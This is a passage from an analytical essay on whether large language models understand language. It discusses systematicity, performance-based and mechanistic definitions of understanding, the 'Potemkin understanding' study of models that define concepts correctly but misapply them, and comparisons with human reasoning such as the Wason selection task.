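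In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the related claim that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property *systematicity*. A tourist who had memorised a phrasebook might know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker does. They used this against the neural networks of the time. Someone could build a network that handled only one of the sentences, so a network that handled both would be systematic by accident. Its systematicity would not be accidental if its representations had parts that combined by rules, but in their view the network would then just be a new way to build a traditional symbol-processing machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore wanted an explanation of why a system must be able to understand recombined sentences, as well as evidence that it can.

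A shared representation could fail both tests. The model's state might represent "Ann, then Ben, then Carla" as a single unit that works in every form but can't be taken apart and rearranged into "Carla, then Ann, then Ben". With three people and three events, there are six ways to assign the people to the events and six orders for the events, which makes 36 stories from one small vocabulary. A model that met the constraint should handle all 36 about equally well. A researcher should also be able to swap Ann and Ben inside the copied state and get the matching answer. The experiment that replaced France with China inside Claude did something like this for facts about countries, with mixed success.

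Language models sometimes fail to recombine information they have learned. Ohmer and colleagues mention a 2023 finding that GPT models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't produce "B is A". This failure involved facts learned in training, and models are usually much better at reversing a statement in the prompt. So a model may be able to recombine the parts of a story in its prompt more freely than facts from its training.

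### Reliable use

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, think that debates about meaning and inner models make no progress because nobody defines the terms. They define understanding by performance alone, relative to a scope, which is a set of questions and how often each comes up. Each possible answer gets a score between 0 and 1. A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0. "I don't know" can score well as an answer to an unsolved problem but may score 0 when the question is what 1 + 1 equals.

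The second condition is strict. A system has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer only if no more than about one in 2,000 of its answers is ridiculous. The condition also takes many questions to check. An examiner would need about 3,000 random questions in a row without a ridiculous answer to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

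For the puzzle about Ann, the examiner would first have to set the scope. It could be limited to the order of three events in English, or it could be much larger and cover the same questions in any language or code. It should also include stories that leave the answer open. For example, if Ann left and Ben arrived, both before Carla called, nobody can tell whether Ann had left when Ben arrived.

Under this definition, a system either understands a scope or doesn't, so understanding comes in degrees only in that the scope can be wider or the pass mark higher. The definition also makes the shared representation irrelevant. Block's look-up table would understand any scope it could pass, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to accept that, since they hold that we can learn nothing from looking inside a system except how well it answers.

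*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* looks at models' internal mechanisms instead, and distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model has a feature that responds to one thing under many descriptions. A feature for "before" that works in every language would be an example. At the second, the model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. It would represent that Ann left before Ben arrived, and update this on learning that she came back. At the highest, it has a compact mechanism that derives many facts from a principle, such as a general rule that puts any three events in order. The imagined experiment would establish the second level at most, because the model might have used a template to work out the order held in the copied state. Cruder mechanisms also remain active alongside better ones, so the same model may be at different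 levels for different questions.

### Many forms, one task

A shared representation of the puzzle about Ann can account for success on only one task, even if the model succeeds in every form. Other tasks might ask whether Ann could have opened the door for Ben when he arrived, or whether Ben is lying when he says that he found Ann at home. Both questions depend on the same order of events, but the first also requires knowing that people who have gone can't open doors, and the second requires knowing the difference between a lie and a mistake. A model could represent the order of events in a way that works in every form and still be unable to use it to answer these questions.

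Bender and Koller recommend testing models on many tasks, because a word's conventional meaning stays the same across tasks. That calls for experiments that keep the form fixed and vary the task.

### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, working entirely in English and varying what a model had to do with a concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were all façade.

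Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haiku with the same mistake. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if any interpretation found among people that agrees with *f\** on *S* agrees with it everywhere, so nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept could answer every question correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on *S* but differs elsewhere. An exam for people is therefore a reliable test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

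The researchers used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to use the concept.

| Use of the concept | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
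| Judge whether an example fits | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for judging, is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model that only guessed would score 1. The researchers describe doubling only where guessing would be right half the time, and their table applies it only to judging. The published margins of error also fit this reading, so the models probably got about 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks wrong. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates on the grounds that doubling inflates them, but the writing and editing rates were probably not doubled.

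In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to finish a third line with a word that rhymed with "out", but wrote "soft". When asked, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would give this combination of answers. The post's writer replies that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. The missing comparison group is the study's biggest gap. The researchers checked only informally that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, which is easy to believe about "out" and "soft", but less so about game theory. Even so, the post's writer doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

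The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as a definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on new examples. However, success seems to have required ten correct answers out of ten, which a model with 95 per cent accuracy would achieve only 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested whether the models had a coherent but mistaken idea of each concept by having them write an example or a counterexample and then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time, compared with only about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but answers alone can't show that. GPT-4o might have had one sound representation of rhyme and slipped when choosing a word, much as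 people make typing errors that they spot on rereading. The low rates for the reasoning models fit this explanation.

A second test fits it less well. The models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. On this test, o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a grader can also overlook mistakes. But that treats every mistake as a misunderstanding, when a model could understand what a cousin is and still miscount the generations.

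*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar gap for procedures, in which models flawlessly explain how to compare decimals but can't reliably compare them. It attributes the gap to separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. If that is right, a model could use the same representation in every language, but only to explain procedures and not to carry them out.

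A correct definition may also be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions that the researchers had subtly falsified, and every model accepted 69 of the false ones. In one case, the researchers removed the words that limited "conversational" to interaction between a user and a system, so the definition also covered two systems exchanging messages. The researchers concede that people would find such changes hard to spot. But in 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected, so reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the error.

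These results cast doubt on one of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proposals. To reduce the thousands of questions their test needs, they would have a system explain its answers, assuming that a system that explains an answer well can also answer many similar questions. The results don't refute this assumption, because the models failed after giving general definitions, not explanations of particular answers. Still, an examiner would need to check the assumption for each model.

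The same kind of test would work for the Ann, Ben and Carla example. A model could explain that if one event comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third. The tester could then ask it to change as few words as possible in the example to make the answer "no". Changing only one "before" to "after" leaves the answer open, so the model has to change both. A model that explained the rule perfectly but changed only one would have a potemkin understanding of "before", unless it noticed the mistake when checking its work.

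### People also depend on notation

Most people who can do long division would be stuck if they had to divide MCCCXCII by XXIX using only Roman numerals. The method relies on columns for units, tens and hundreds, which Roman numerals don't have. They would rewrite the problem as 1392 ÷ 29, get 48, and write XLVIII. Using Arabic numerals as a pivot wouldn't show that they don't understand division, so a model's use of a pivot alone doesn't show that it lacks understanding either. Some might notice that they could subtract XXIX repeatedly and count the steps, which works in any notation. That would show a better grasp of division than the column method does.

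Most programmers would fail to write a Brainfuck program if they tried to keep the tape in their heads. Many could write the one for Ann's puzzle with paper and an afternoon, and those who failed could still explain in English what the program had to do.

By this comparison, we can excuse a model's failure when the form adds work to the task and the model succeeds once that work is gone. Written reasoning can help a model the way paper helps a person, and it helped Qwen with the invented digit language. We can't excuse a model that still fails with this help, or one that fails when the form adds almost no work. For example, GPT-3.5 changed some of its answers when Ohmer and colleagues switched a one-line instruction to German.

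People who can't divide in Roman numerals also usually know that they can't. A model behaves like them when it responds that it can't do the division and offers to convert the problem, but not when it confidently gives a wrong answer. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested rarely responded that they couldn't solve a problem.

Human understanding is also uneven across familiar forms. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. Most people succeed when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that only adults may drink beer. Psychologists dispute whether testing a rule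 and enforcing one are the same task. If they are, most people would not count as understanding "if" under a standard that requires success in every familiar form.

Giving people and models the same questions, as Moskvina and colleagues did, is therefore fairer than holding models to an ideal that people don't meet. By that standard, the models' poor results in Japanese count against them, because the native speakers were also limited to one-word answers.
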